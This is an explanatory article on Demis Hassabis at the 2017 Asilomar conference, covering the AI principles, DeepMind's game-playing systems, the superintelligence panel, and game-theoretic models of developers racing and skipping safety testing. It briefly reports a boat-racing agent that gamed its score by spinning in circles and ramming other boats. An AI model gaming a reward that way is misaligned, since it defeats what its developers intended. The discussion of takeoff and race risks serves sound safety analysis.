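# Demis Hassabis at the 2017 Asilomar conference on beneficial AI

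## The conference, its principles and Hassabis's part in it

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, held the Asilomar Conference on Beneficial AI in January 2017 at the Asilomar conference grounds in Pacific Grove, California. Artificial intelligence (AI) researchers, company heads, economists, lawyers and philosophers spent two and a half days discussing how advanced AI could benefit people and what might go wrong. The best-known result is a list of 23 non-binding guidelines, the Asilomar AI Principles. Demis Hassabis, co-founder and chief executive of the AI company DeepMind, appeared on stage three times on Saturday 7 January and signed the principles.

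Three terms recur in the discussions. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do the full range of intellectual tasks people can do. The conference programme also called it human-level AI, and Tegmark, the institute's president, uses the two names for the same thing in *Life 3.0*, published later that year. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than the best human minds in nearly every field. Takeoff is the passage from human-level AI to superintelligence, and it is fast if it takes days and slow if it takes years. A slow takeoff would give people time to notice and correct mistakes, which a fast one might not. Whether any takeoff would happen was an open question in 2017, and a workshop just before the conference had a panel on "fast takeoff, slow takeoff or no takeoff".

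### From Puerto Rico to Asilomar

The institute was founded in 2014 by a group that included the physicist Max Tegmark, the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn and the AI researcher Viktoriya Krakovna. Open Philanthropy's *Future of Life Institute general support*, an account of its grant to the institute for 2016, describes the institute as a research and outreach group working to reduce global catastrophic risks, which for the institute meant nuclear war as well as AI.

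The Future of Life Institute held its first large AI meeting in San Juan, Puerto Rico, in January 2015. The institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) lists Hassabis and his DeepMind co-founders, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman, on the scientific organising committee. Hassabis also spoke there, in a session on how and when people might create human-level AI. The meeting produced an open letter calling for research on robust and beneficial AI, which all three founders signed, according to the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015). Elon Musk then funded a $10 million research programme, described in GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant*, and the institute awarded grants to 37 teams.

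The Future of Life Institute first planned the Asilomar conference, the sequel to an earlier one, for 2016 and expected it to cost at least $150,000. The institute's *2016 Annual Report* (2017) puts conference spending at 6% of a $2.6 million budget, or about $156,000, most of it on preparations for Asilomar. The sponsors were Musk, Tallinn, the investor Alexander Tamas, the Open Philanthropy Project and the Center for Brains, Minds, and Machines. Musk and Tallinn also sat with Hassabis on the conference's superintelligence panel.

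About twice as many people attended as in Puerto Rico. The 2016 report gives about 160, while the Future of Life Institute's *2017 Annual Report* (2018) gives 146. Attendees included the AI researchers Stuart Russell and Yoshua Bengio, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, the economist Jeffrey Sachs and Anthony Romero of the American Civil Liberties Union. Larry Page and Eric Schmidt came from Google, DeepMind's owner. The grant recipients met for two days of technical talks before the main conference opened.

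### Hassabis on the programme

Hassabis attended Asilomar as the head of DeepMind, one of the most prominent AI laboratories in the world. He and his co-founders had started the company in London in 2010, and Google bought it in 2014. According to the Royal Academy of Engineering's *Dr Demis Hassabis FREng*, DeepMind developed deep reinforcement learning, which trains a neural network by trial and error to choose actions that earn more reward. The technique was part of AlphaGo, the program that defeated Lee Sedol, a world champion at the board game Go, in 2016. Experts said the win came a decade earlier than expected.

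The official schedule in *Beneficial AI 2017* (Conn, 2017), published for the institute, lists all three of Hassabis's appearances on the Saturday. He gave the first talk in the morning session on creating human-level AI, followed by the inventor Ray Kurzweil of Google and Yann LeCun of Facebook. He then joined LeCun, Bengio and five others on a panel about the same subject. In the afternoon he was one of nine people on the superintelligence panel, with Musk, Tallinn, Russell, Kurzweil, the philosophers Nick Bostrom and David Chalmers, the computer scientist Bart Selman and the writer Sam Harris. They discussed what would probably happen if people built human-level AI, and what they would like to happen.

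DeepMind had other speakers on the programme:

- Krakovna, who worked for DeepMind as well as the institute, gave a talk on the Friday morning.
- Suleyman sat on a Friday panel about how AI automates and augments work.
- Legg gave a talk in the superintelligence session, then joined Krakovna on a panel about technical research.

No one from DeepMind sat on the scientific organising committee this time, although Krakovna was among the local organisers. Hassabis had helped shape the Puerto Rico meeting and came to this one as a speaker.

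The public record of the event is deliberately incomplete. The organisers had promised confidentiality under what they jokingly called a "FrieNDA", and they posted videos and slides only with the speaker's approval, so the record of Hassabis at Asilomar is limited to what he was willing to make public. The schedule links to videos of all three of his appearances but not of Legg's talk. This is a significant gap because Legg, also a DeepMind founder, gave a whole talk on superintelligence, while Hassabis discussed it as one of nine panellists. The breakout sessions were not recorded either. Slate Star Codex's *Notes From The Asilomar Conference On Beneficial AI* (2017), a blog post by an attendee, gives general impressions and mostly leaves out names, since conference policy discouraged reports of who said what.

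Sam Harris' *Superintelligence* (2017) includes the panel recording, dated 30 January, which had more than 300,000 views by the time of the institute's annual report.

### How the attendees wrote the principles

The Future of Life Institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017) describes how the organisers drafted the principles. They began by reading existing reports on the opportunities and dangers of AI and compiling a long list of views on how to manage the technology. They then looked for overlaps and reduced the list to a set of draft principles. Before the conference, they surveyed attendees for improvements and additions and revised the draft heavily.

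At Asilomar, small groups revised the draft principles. They added some, reworded others and in several cases wrote competing versions of the same principle. The organisers then surveyed all the attendees on every version and kept only the 23 principles that at least 90% of them supported.

The small-group discussions varied by table. At the one where Scott Alexander of Slate Star Codex sat, a Harvard professor explained the moral idea behind each proposal and led the group to an answer. Other tables, by his girlfriend's account, "did everything short of come to blows". Alexander also thought the conference had been very good at convincing everyone that they all agreed on the value of AI safety research, whether or not they did. His remark is a reason to treat the 90% figure with care. It measures support for each principle as worded, and wording is likely to be broad if 90% of a group that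 included both Musk and open sceptics of superintelligence would accept it.

Seven of the principles bear on what Hassabis said that day. In paraphrase from the Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017), with their original numbers, they are:

- Research culture (4): researchers and developers of AI should foster cooperation, trust and transparency among themselves.
- Race avoidance (5): teams developing AI should actively cooperate to prevent corner-cutting, which means skipping or shortening safety work in order to finish before a rival.
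- AI arms race (18): the world should avoid an arms race in lethal autonomous weapons.
- Capability caution (19): as there is no consensus, people should avoid strong assumptions about the upper limits of future AI.
- Risks (21): planning and mitigation must be in proportion to the expected impact of a risk, especially a catastrophic or existential one.
- Recursive self-improvement (22): strict safety and control measures must apply to AI systems designed to improve or copy themselves in a way that could rapidly increase their quality or quantity.
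- Common good (23): developers should build superintelligence only in the service of widely shared ethical ideals, and for all humanity, not for one state or organisation.

The arms race principle covers only weapons. A contest between companies to reach AGI first comes under the race avoidance principle, which calls for cooperation on safety standards. None of the 23 principles calls on anyone to slow down or pause, so a laboratory could work as fast as it liked and still comply, provided that its safety work kept up. Only the principles on risks, self-improvement and privacy use "must", while the rest use "should" or something softer. DeepMind belonged to a single organisation, Google, and the common good principle does not specify who would judge whether a company's superintelligence served humanity.

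Hassabis endorsed the list. The Irish Times' *Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk endorse new AI code* names him among the prominent supporters, along with Kurzweil and LeCun, and the encyclopedia article *Asilomar Conference on Beneficial AI* includes him among the notable signatories. More than 1,500 people had signed by the end of January 2017, according to the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *CSER at the Asilomar Beneficial AI 2017 Conference* (2017). The count on the institute's page has since reached 5,720, including 1,797 AI and robotics researchers and 3,923 others. His signature is firmer evidence of his position than the conference vote, which shows how many attendees supported a principle but not who they were.

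### What critics objected to

The most obvious weakness of the principles is that nobody can enforce them. Joshua Greene, a Harvard psychologist who attended the conference, said so in an interview for *Safe Artificial Intelligence May Start with Collaboration* (Conn, 2017). He still thought the list was useful because it could establish norms and expectations before anyone had a strong incentive to break them. Susan Craw, a computing professor, liked the research culture principle but doubted it would work as well in companies, which look for competitive advantage, as in universities.

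Greene's argument depends on timing, and the incentive to cut corners may already exist. *Can AI Remain Safe as Companies Race to Develop It?* (Conn, 2017), published seven months after the conference, quotes Musk's view that companies have to race to build AI because otherwise a competitor that does so will crush them. In the same article, Greene calls cutting corners on safety selfish because it puts a developer's private good above the public good. If Musk is right, that explanation is incomplete, because a developer who would prefer to be careful might still cut corners for fear that a less careful rival would win. A shared norm helps such a developer only if there is some reason to expect the rival to keep it.

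Patrick Lin, a philosopher who attended and signed the principles, had a related worry. In *Patrick Lin Interview* (Conn, 2017), he pointed out that doctors, lawyers and architects have professional codes because they must be trained and licensed, while anyone who can write code may work on AI. He considered norms much better than nothing but expected "a rough ride" if they were the main line of defence.

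Other critics objected to the wording. In their Guardian article *It's time for some messy, democratic discussions about the future of AI*, Stilgoe and Maynard (2017) welcomed the sentiments but called them "all rather Motherhood and Apple Pie". Slate Star Codex described most of the proposals as generic platitudes. The principle on risks requires efforts "commensurate" with expected impact, and Lin asked whether this refers to the probability of a disaster, the damage, or the two multiplied together. Multiplication gives odd results at the extremes. Lin's example is a danger to everyone in the world with a probability of 0.000001 per cent. If it would kill all of the roughly 7.5 billion people alive in 2017, the expected toll is 75 deaths, fewer than many ordinary hazards cause. If one also counts all the future generations who would never live, the same danger can outweigh nearly everything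 else, so two signatories could accept the principle and disagree completely about what to do.

Signatories disagreed about the capability caution principle. Dan Weld, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, told the institute that he agreed with it as a scientist but that it bothered him. He read it as a hint that superhuman AI was coming very soon, and he thought job losses and terrorist misuse of AI were more pressing. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, took it to mean that safety researchers should assume AI will become as capable as possible and prepare for that.

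Bill Hibbard, who has written on AI safety and had attended the Puerto Rico meeting, refused to sign. The list has two principles on transparency about what AI systems do: it should be possible to find out why a system caused harm, and a judicial decision involving AI should come with an explanation that a competent person can audit. Hibbard (2017), in *The Asilomar AI Principles Should Include Transparency About the Purpose and Means*, called this much too narrow. He argued that many effects of advanced AI will be too subtle for people to perceive, so the public needs to know the purpose and methods of every advanced system. Otherwise, people must trust a technological elite to interpret phrases such as "human values" fairly.

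Hibbard anticipated the objection that openness would help malicious developers. He replied that algorithms give a competitor a lead of only a year or so, and that such developers really need data and large amounts of computing power, which governments can detect. His claim about detection is hard to test, but his reading of the text is sound. The research culture principle mentions transparency only among researchers and developers, so a company could honour it while telling the public very little. Hibbard added that he and two like-minded colleagues would have argued for a stronger principle if the organisers had invited them.

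The Future of Life Institute's *January, 2017 Newsletter* (2017) presented the list as material for "vigorous discussion" and as a set of aspirational goals, and the institute went on to publish articles examining the principles one at a time. Those articles repeat a comment by the AI researcher Toby Walsh that the list was "just a start" and a work in progress. Tegmark went further in the report on 2017, writing that the principles "had real teeth". He meant that the 2015 open letter had been vague about keeping AI beneficial, whereas leading researchers had now signed a text that mentions superintelligence, recursive self-improvement and existential risk. This was a real change from two years before in what scientists would say in public, though it gave nobody the power to hold signatories to the text.

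## The talk and panel on creating human-level AI

The organisers set three questions for the Saturday morning session: whether human-level AI would happen and how, what obstacles remained, and how to make future systems robust enough to do what people want without malfunctioning or getting hacked. After the talks, Hassabis sat on a panel with LeCun, Bengio, Jürgen Schmidhuber of the Swiss AI Lab, Anca Dragan of Berkeley, Oren Etzioni of the Allen Institute, Guru Banavar of IBM and Tom Gruber of Apple. There appears to be no published transcript of his talk or panel remarks, and the attendee's notes on Slate Star Codex do not name him.

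The fullest record of Hassabis's views in that period is the Strachey Lecture (Hassabis, 2016), which he gave at the University of Oxford on 24 February 2016, less than eleven months before Asilomar. He lectured again in Cambridge on 20 March 2017, ten weeks after the conference. Uberdude, a Go player who was in the audience, called most of that lecture the standard DeepMind story in a forum post, *Exploring the Frontiers of Knowledge (Demis Hassabis)* (2017). Hassabis's account of DeepMind's research seems to have changed little between the two lectures, though neither is evidence of the words he used at Asilomar.

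### One learning system for many tasks

At Oxford, Hassabis described DeepMind's mission as two steps, solving intelligence and then using it to solve everything else. About 200 scientists and engineers were working on the first step. They wanted the same algorithms to learn many different tasks from raw data, without hand-written rules. He contrasted this with Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in the late 1990s. Its programmers had written its chess knowledge by hand, and it could not have played even noughts and crosses without being reprogrammed from scratch.

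DeepMind's main method was reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries to reach a goal in some environment. The agent builds a model of the environment from its observations, which are usually incomplete and noisy. It uses the model to predict what will happen next and chooses the action that seems most likely to bring it closer to the goal. The action may change the environment, which leads to a new observation, and the cycle repeats.

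Hassabis claimed that reinforcement learning would be enough for human-level intelligence if researchers could make it work perfectly. His reason was that brains use it. Experiments on monkeys in the 1990s showed that dopamine neurons carry out a form of it called temporal-difference learning, in which the learner corrects its forecast of reward whenever events turn out better or worse than expected. But brains do many other things as well, so this evidence shows that reinforcement learning can be part of a general intelligence, not that it is sufficient. Elsewhere in the lecture he called it a "vital component", which is easier to defend.

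He also used neuroscience to decide where to spend money and time. The head of a laboratory has to decide whether a promising technique deserves five years of work or ten, and how many people to assign to it. If the brain does something similar, that gives some assurance that the technique can scale up. He was interested in the brain's algorithms and overall architecture, and considered the details of individual synapses too low-level to be useful.

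Hassabis believed that a thinking machine needs a rich stream of sensory data and a way to act. Many people who share this view build robots, but DeepMind used games. A game can supply unlimited training data, and researchers can run thousands of agents at once. Most games also have a score, so progress is easy to measure. Using games designed by other people also helps avoid bias, because researchers who write their own tests tend to favour their own algorithms without noticing. The approach depends on giving the agent only what a player could see, because access to the game's internal data would be a form of cheating.

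### The Atari agent

DeepMind's first large success with this approach was a program called DQN, which learned to play games for the Atari 2600, an early home console. It used deep reinforcement learning, with a neural network that let it learn from a whole screen of pixels. Researchers had previously used reinforcement learning mostly on toy problems such as small grids.

The agent's input was the raw screen, about 30,000 numbers per frame, its output was a move of the controls, and its reward was the game's score. It had no built-in information about which object it controlled or what earned points. Its network estimated how much future score each available action would bring. The agent usually took the action with the highest estimate, then corrected the estimate based on the result.

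In a conversation at Stanford published by McDowell (2026), Hassabis recalled that for months DeepMind's program lost every game of Pong, a simple bat-and-ball game, 21–0. DeepMind had only a couple of million dollars in funding, and he wondered whether they had started ten or twenty years too early. Then the program won a point, and before long it was winning whole games.

By the time of the Oxford lecture, according to Hassabis, the program could play Space Invaders better than any human after a night of training. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks, it missed most balls in the first 100 games and was about as good as any human after 300. After another 200, it had found the best strategy, which was to dig a tunnel through the side of the wall and send the ball around the back. Its developers had not known about this strategy.

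DQN was general in that it used the same algorithm and settings for every game, but it learned each game from scratch. Hassabis's complaint about Deep Blue therefore applies in part to DQN. A DQN system trained on Breakout could not play chess either, though its developers could retrain it without writing new rules. Hassabis also described DQN as a stimulus-response system, which learned what to do at a given moment but did little long-term planning.

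### AlphaGo

DeepMind took on the board game Go because it requires planning as well as pattern recognition. Two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid, trying to surround territory and capture each other's stones. There are about 10^170 possible positions. A player typically has around 200 possible moves, compared with about 20 in chess, by Hassabis's figures. It is also hard for a program to tell who is winning. Counting the value of the pieces gives a rough answer in chess, but all Go stones are worth the same, and strong players often explain a move only by saying that it felt right.

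Hassabis explained how DeepMind trained two neural networks to supply this intuition:

1. The team downloaded 100,000 games by strong amateurs and trained a policy network to predict the move a player would make in each position.
2. The policy network played millions of games against itself and improved by reinforcement learning, until it beat the original version 80% of the time.
3. The improved network played another 30 million games. The team took one position from each, along with the final result.
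4. They used these 30 million positions to train a value network, which estimates who is winning on a scale from 0 (White) to 1 (Black), with 0.5 for an even game.

During a match, AlphaGo combined the networks with Monte Carlo tree search. The program kept a tree of possible continuations, with a value for each move, and followed the promising branches until it reached a position it had not yet examined. The policy network then proposed a few likely moves, and the value network estimated who was ahead. If there was time, the program also played out a few thousand quick games from that position, counted how many each side won, and combined the result with the value network's estimate. It used the estimate to update the values further up the tree, then started again. When its time ran out, it played the move with the best value.

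The policy network narrows the search by reducing the number of moves considered at each turn. There are 1.6 billion ways to play four moves with 200 choices at each turn, but only 256 with four choices. The value network makes the search shallower, so the program doesn't have to continue every line to the end of the game.

In October 2015 AlphaGo beat Fan Hui, the European champion, 5–0. In DeepMind's ratings, Lee Sedol was at least 600 points above Fan, and so about 400 above that version of AlphaGo. By March 2016 AlphaGo had improved enough to beat Lee 4–1.

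### The Master games

From the end of December 2016, an anonymous player using the names Master and Magister beat many of the world's best professionals on two Go servers. On 4 January 2017, three days before Hassabis's talk at Asilomar, DeepMind confirmed that the player was a new version of AlphaGo (American Go E-Journal, *AlphaGo confirmed as Master/Magister*, 2017). It won all 60 games, according to a match record in slides from the University of Alberta (2017).

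Hassabis said the games were unofficial and played at fast time controls. Fast games leave people little time to think, so the streak is weaker evidence of AlphaGo's superiority than a formal match would have been. AlphaGo settled the question in May 2017 by beating Ke Jie, the top-ranked player, 3–0.

Master also relied less directly on human play. That May, lead researcher David Silver said the team had trained both of Master's networks on games that earlier versions had played against themselves, because these had become the best data available. Okun reported his remarks from the summit in Wuzhen, China, where the Ke Jie match took place.

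Master's openings were unconventional. When Uberdude asked Hassabis about this in Cambridge, he said the team had changed a setting they called "heat", so that the program might choose its fifth-best move if that was only slightly worse than the best. Another forum member said that researchers usually call this setting temperature. If a move has score s and the temperature is T, its chance of selection is proportional to exp(s/T). If two moves score 0.60 and 0.55, the program is about 148 times more likely to choose the better one at a temperature of 0.01, but only 1.6 times more likely at 0.1. Some of the novelty therefore came from this setting, so it does not show that AlphaGo had come to prefer the new openings, although they were clearly good enough to win with.

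At Asilomar, several people discussed what AlphaGo's style implied about human players, according to Slate Star Codex. Centuries ago, masters had dismissed some of its strategies as stupid. One master said he would have slapped a student for trying a strategy that AlphaGo won with. The attendees asked whether generations of brilliant players had come close to the limits of the human mind, or whether conformity had kept them from exploring large parts of the game.

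The Cambridge lecture also gave an example of work on robustness, the organisers' third question. Lee had won his one game against AlphaGo with a move that the program handled badly. DeepMind then trained an "anti-AlphaGo" to choose moves that AlphaGo tended not to explore, so that it could find and fill such gaps. The later version no longer made the mistake, although Uberdude did not know whether this training was the reason. The approach suits Go because the rules limit what an opponent can do, but it would be harder to apply to a system that works among people, where nobody can list every unexpected situation that might arise.

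### What Hassabis thought was missing

Hassabis told the Oxford audience that deep learning was essential but would not be enough without reinforcement learning, memory and other advances. DeepMind was working on memory, attention, concepts, planning, navigation and imagination, and had prototypes in each. The next target was roughly the intelligence of a rat. Agents were learning to find their way through three-dimensional mazes, collect apples and remember where to go.

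Hassabis had studied imagination in his doctoral research on the hippocampus, a part of the brain. Patients with damage there lose the ability to recall old scenes and to picture new ones. Imagination matters for AI because planning requires an agent to consider situations that have not happened yet. AlphaGo could do so easily, since the rules of Go determine exactly what the board will look like after any move. An agent in an unfamiliar building has no such rules and must learn a model of the world that is good enough to plan with.

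He also wanted systems to transfer what they learned in one domain to a completely new one. In a clip titled *Demis Hassabis: Transfer learning is key to AGI*, he says that his experience of other board games helps him with any new one, and that no machine can yet do this. He thinks the answer is abstract concepts, which leave out the perceptual details of the setting where they were learned. The clip is undated, so he may not have held exactly this view in January 2017, but it addresses the weakness that DQN had shown.

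### The routes LeCun and Bengio proposed

LeCun disagreed with Hassabis about where most of a machine's knowledge should come from. In *A Path to AI*, LeCun (2017) argued that machines lack common sense and can acquire it only by observing how the world works. One of his examples was the sentence "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too large". People know at once that "it" is the trophy because they know how objects and containers behave.

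LeCun's main argument was about how much information a machine gets from different kinds of learning. In reinforcement learning, it predicts an occasional reward, which provides a few bits per trial. Human labels provide between 10 and 10,000 bits. Predicting missing parts of the input, such as the next frames of a video, provides millions of bits, though these are less reliable. He quoted a calculation by the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton that, because the brain has about 10^14 synapses and a person lives for about 10^9 seconds, learning requires about 10^5 constraints per second, which only perception can provide. LeCun compared prediction to a cake, labelled data to the icing and reinforcement learning to the cherry. He added that reinforcement learning without a model of the world worked in games but not really in the real world.

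This directly challenged a programme built on games, though LeCun said he did not mean it as a jab. The two men agreed more on what an agent should eventually look like. LeCun's proposed agent had a world simulator for trying out actions before taking them, and the agent Hassabis described at Oxford also built a model and planned with it. LeCun conceded that prediction was far from solved. When several futures are plausible, a simple system predicts their average, which in video is a blur. He thought the remedy was adversarial training, in which a second network learns to tell predicted futures from real ones.

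In *Creating Human-Level AI*, a talk given the day before, Bengio (2017) stressed how far there was to go. All the industrial successes of deep learning so far had relied on labelled data, and the systems often learned superficial clues, such as that green scenery means there is an animal in the picture. He wanted machines to discover underlying causes, understand language, plan over several timescales, and use predictive models to reason about dangerous situations they had rarely or never met. He agreed with LeCun about learning without labels, but also thought some features of the world can be discovered only by acting in it, which is closer to Hassabis's view.

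Later events favoured LeCun's view about where knowledge comes from. In the conversation McDowell published, Hassabis said his only scientific surprise in 15 years was probably how well transformers, the neural networks behind modern language models, had worked for language. They learned it from the internet without having to act in the world. LeCun's slides had listed filling in missing words as a form of predictive learning, although the techniques that most excited him in 2017 were for images and video. Hassabis still sees a role for reinforcement learning. He suggests that human testers, who live in the physical world, pass some of their understanding to the models when they rate answers.

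### What he meant by responsible development

Hassabis spent only a few sentences on ethics at Oxford. He said that people must use AI ethically and responsibly, like any powerful technology, and that the public debate should start now even though human-level AI was decades away. He had said almost the same in an earlier lecture, where he estimated "many decades", as reported in the Royal Television Society's *Will smart machines out-create us?*.

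This leaves out the problem of giving an AI system the right goal, which is easy to overlook in games because they come with a score. LeCun and Bengio both addressed it at Asilomar. LeCun proposed a goal with two parts. One is a fixed safeguard, which he compared to an instinct, and the system learns the other by observing its human trainers and working out what they value. Bengio also wanted machines to learn human values, partly because people disagree about ethics and so cannot write the answer down. Slate Star Codex pointed out, however, that people's actions are often a poor guide to their values. DeepMind had people working on such questions, including Krakovna and Legg, so a short public lecture is weak evidence of how much Hassabis cared about these questions.

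### The gaps he names in 2026

At Stanford, Hassabis said he expected AGI in 2030, give or take a year. That date is about 14 years after he told the Oxford audience that AGI was decades away.

At Davos in January 2026, he was more specific about what is missing. In a discussion with Dario Amodei of Anthropic, which the World Economic Forum published, he said there might be "one or two missing ingredients". His example was the ability to come up with a new question or hypothesis, which he considered much harder than solving an existing problem. The closest item on the Oxford list is imagination, but the list did not include this ability as such. AlphaGo had found new strategies, but people had invented the game and decided what counted as winning.

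AI also still falls short in the physical world, as it did in 2016, when DeepMind trained its agents in simulations and hoped to move on to robots eventually. Hassabis told the Davos audience that his definition of AGI includes working robots. He expected AI to improve itself more easily in coding and mathematics, where a system can check its answers quickly, than in natural science, where testing a prediction may require an experiment.

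## The superintelligence panel and the case for agreeing to slow down

Tegmark chaired the superintelligence panel on the Saturday afternoon. According to Pepping's *AI Superintelligence* (2017), the panel began with quick questions, then discussed the timescale, how to slow AI down, risks and ways to reduce them, and finally the benefits. The fullest written record of the remarks seems to be a partial transcript in the Trustless Computing Association's *AI leaders agree on urgent need for global governance and oversight*. According to its introduction, most of the panel now put their hopes in international governance and regulation, but the remarks quoted below it support this for only a few of the nine panelists.

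On *conversations, debates, and panels*, a page of videos on his website, Chalmers calls the session "very crowded" and writes that "it didn't really work". Nine speakers shared roughly an hour, and Hassabis made his argument about coordination in only a few sentences.

### The quick questions and takeoff

Tegmark asked the panellists whether superintelligence was possible, whether it would happen and whether they wanted it to. They could answer "yes", "no" or "it's complicated". Nearly everyone said yes to the first two questions. Musk jokingly answered "No" to one of them, but accounts differ on which.

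Metz (2018), in *Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and the Feud Over Killer Robots*, puts the joke at the first question. In that account, the others each said yes as the microphone came down the line, and the audience laughed at Musk's answer because they knew he thought superintelligence was possible and very dangerous. Marketing AI Institute's *What Elon Musk, Nick Bostrom and Demis Hassabis Think* reports a unanimous yes to the first question and puts the joke at the second, where Bostrom said "probably". The Next Web's *Stephen Hawking thinks AI will cure disease if it doesn't kill us* (2017) also reports a unanimous yes to the first. These accounts can't be checked against the partial transcript, which does not cover this part of the session. All three indicate that Hassabis thought superintelligence was possible, and the institute's indicates that he also expected it to happen. Harris added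 that only a catastrophe or some other world-changing event would prevent it. None of the three accounts gives the panellists' individual answers on whether they wanted superintelligence.

Tegmark then asked how long it would take to get from human-level AI to superintelligence. According to 33rd Square's *A Super-Powered Panel Discusses Superintelligence* (2017), everyone said years except Musk, who was playing to the crowd.

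Marketing AI Institute instead describes a split between years and days. Musk, at least, was serious in his reasoning that once an AI is as smart as the most inventive human, it might take only days to become smarter than all of humanity combined.

Big Think took these answers as forecasts of when superintelligence would arrive, and the introduction to the partial transcript describes the whole panel as agreeing that it might be only years or a decade away. This is probably a misreading. 33rd Square also reports Tegmark's comment that the timescale makes the difference between a hard (fast) and a soft (slow) takeoff, so the question was about the interval after human-level AI.

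Selman expected AI to pass human ability in a number of areas, but not all at once. Kevin Kelly, a technology writer, took a similar idea much further in his reply to the panel, *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, published on The Technium. He argued that intelligence has many dimensions and that "smarter than humans" is therefore meaningless. A squirrel can remember where it left several thousand acorns, which no person could do, and a calculator is better than people at arithmetic. He also thought that thinking alone could not cure cancer, because researchers need experiments, which take time.

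His point about experiments is a good reason to doubt a takeoff of a few days, at least in the natural sciences. The point about dimensions is weaker, because superintelligence doesn't require a single scale: a system could beat the best people on each of many separate measures. Kelly replied that every design involves trade-offs, so no one system will do everything better than people. But trade-offs limit human minds too, and they give no reason to think that the limit for machines lies below human ability.

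### What Hassabis proposed

Bostrom said it would be great if the transition went slowly, but he found it hard to see how it could when the first developer to reach superintelligence would gain so much. He could imagine it only if a developer had no close rival and so could stop and think. He considered the overall speed of AI progress very hard to change, and thought the best option might be to ensure that whoever got there first had a large enough lead to slow down for a few months.

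Hassabis thought that rivals might slow down together. His argument, put together from two remarks in the partial transcript, has four parts:

1. Developers racing to finish first will be tempted to cut safety work, because it adds nothing to an AI's capability and may even hold it back a bit.
2. The most capable developers should therefore agree on safety procedures, and perhaps agree to verify their systems even if that takes three years.
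3. Agreement will be especially hard on a global scale, when national governments are involved.
4. People have not thought enough about how many advanced AIs there should be and who should set their goals.

He called this "the coordination problem", meaning that developers would all be better off if they all acted carefully, but none can count on the others to do so. Under the race avoidance principle, developers should also cooperate to avoid cutting corners, but three years of verification would go well beyond that. Hassabis introduced the idea tentatively, with "maybe". He did not say whether developers would stop building more capable systems in the meantime, though verification would achieve little if they continued. According to McDowell, he was still worried in 2026 about a "race to the bottom" among the leading laboratories.

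### Whether safety work adds capability

The political scientists and lawyers at Asilomar who thought about AI races had reached much the same view. Slate Star Codex reported that if two teams are equally close to superintelligence and the first to finish gains a large advantage, both will probably skip safety testing. If Musk was right that takeoff would take days, a team that finished a week early could end up far ahead of everyone else. If progress takes years and is as uneven as Selman expected, a team loses less by being careful and coming second.

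Hassabis's claim that safety work adds no capability is only partly true. A commenter in *AI arms race*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, suggested that teams would have to make their AI safe in some respects for it to be effective in the real world. Metz describes an experiment that fits this suggestion. OpenAI trained a system to win as many points as it could in a boat-racing game, and it won them by spinning in circles, hitting walls and ramming other boats. Anyone who wanted to sell a system that steered boats would have to fix this behavior, whether or not they had a rival.

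The claim is more convincing for dangers that do not show up in ordinary use. A developer could spend years looking for a rare failure, find nothing and have no better product at the end. A three-year verification period would protect this kind of work.

### The race model

Bostrom had already studied the incentives in such a race. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, c − s, wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

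When µ is high, ability matters much more than risk-taking, so a team gains little by cutting precautions. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is its enmity towards the rival. A team does not care who wins if e is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if e is 1.

Armstrong and his co-authors looked for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can do better by changing only its own. In the simplest case, nobody knows any team's capability, including their own, so all teams choose the same s and each wins with probability 1/n. Suppose one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε:

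- Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning is worth s, and a rival's win is worth s(1 − e), so the difference is se and the expected gain is εse/µ.
- It also runs an extra risk of disaster in the races it would have won anyway, which costs ε/n.

The gain and the cost are equal when s = µ/(en). If this comes to 1 or more, every team takes full precautions.

The model has similar formulas for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With µ = 1, they give these probabilities of disaster:

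| Teams | Enmity | Teams know nothing | Teams know their own capability | Teams know every capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

More enmity between teams and, here, a larger number of teams make disaster more likely. Surprisingly, so does information about the teams' relative strength, because a team that knows it is weak has a reason to gamble, and a leader that knows a rival is close has a reason to cut precautions.

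When capabilities are public, the leading team's safety level is its lead over the second team divided by the teams' enmity, up to a maximum of 1. This supports what Bostrom said on the panel, since a leader takes more precautions when its lead is larger. The model is less encouraging for Hassabis, because developers who verify each other's systems will learn how capable those systems are. If two teams at full enmity go from knowing nothing to knowing everything, the risk rises from 50% to 67%. If the same openness also halves their enmity, the risk falls to 42%. Armstrong and colleagues recognised that secrecy can hinder trust and make agreements harder to reach.

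Hassabis's first premise is an assumption of the model, in which precautions always lower a team's score. The model has no government, and the LessWrong discussion includes a proposal to add a regulator.

### An invented example with two laboratories

A simpler case, with invented numbers, shows when an agreement could hold. Two laboratories are racing to build a powerful AI, and each can test its system for safety or skip the tests. If both make the same choice, each wins half the time. If only one skips the tests, it wins 90% of the time. The winning system is safe 95% of the time if it was tested and 70% of the time if it wasn't. Winning safely is worth 1 and a disaster is worth 0.

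Suppose each laboratory values a safe win by its rival at 0.3, which is an enmity of 0.7 in the race model. If both test, each expects 0.5 × 0.95 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.95 × 0.3, or about 0.62. A laboratory that skips testing while its rival tests expects 0.9 × 0.70 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.95 × 0.3, or about 0.66. The table gives laboratory A's expected value in every case, both when a rival's safe win is worth 0.3 and when it is worth 0.9.

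| A's choice | B's choice | Rival's safe win worth 0.3 | Rival's safe win worth 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test | Test | 0.62 | 0.90 |
| Skip | Test | 0.66 | 0.72 |
| Test | Skip | 0.28 | 0.66 |
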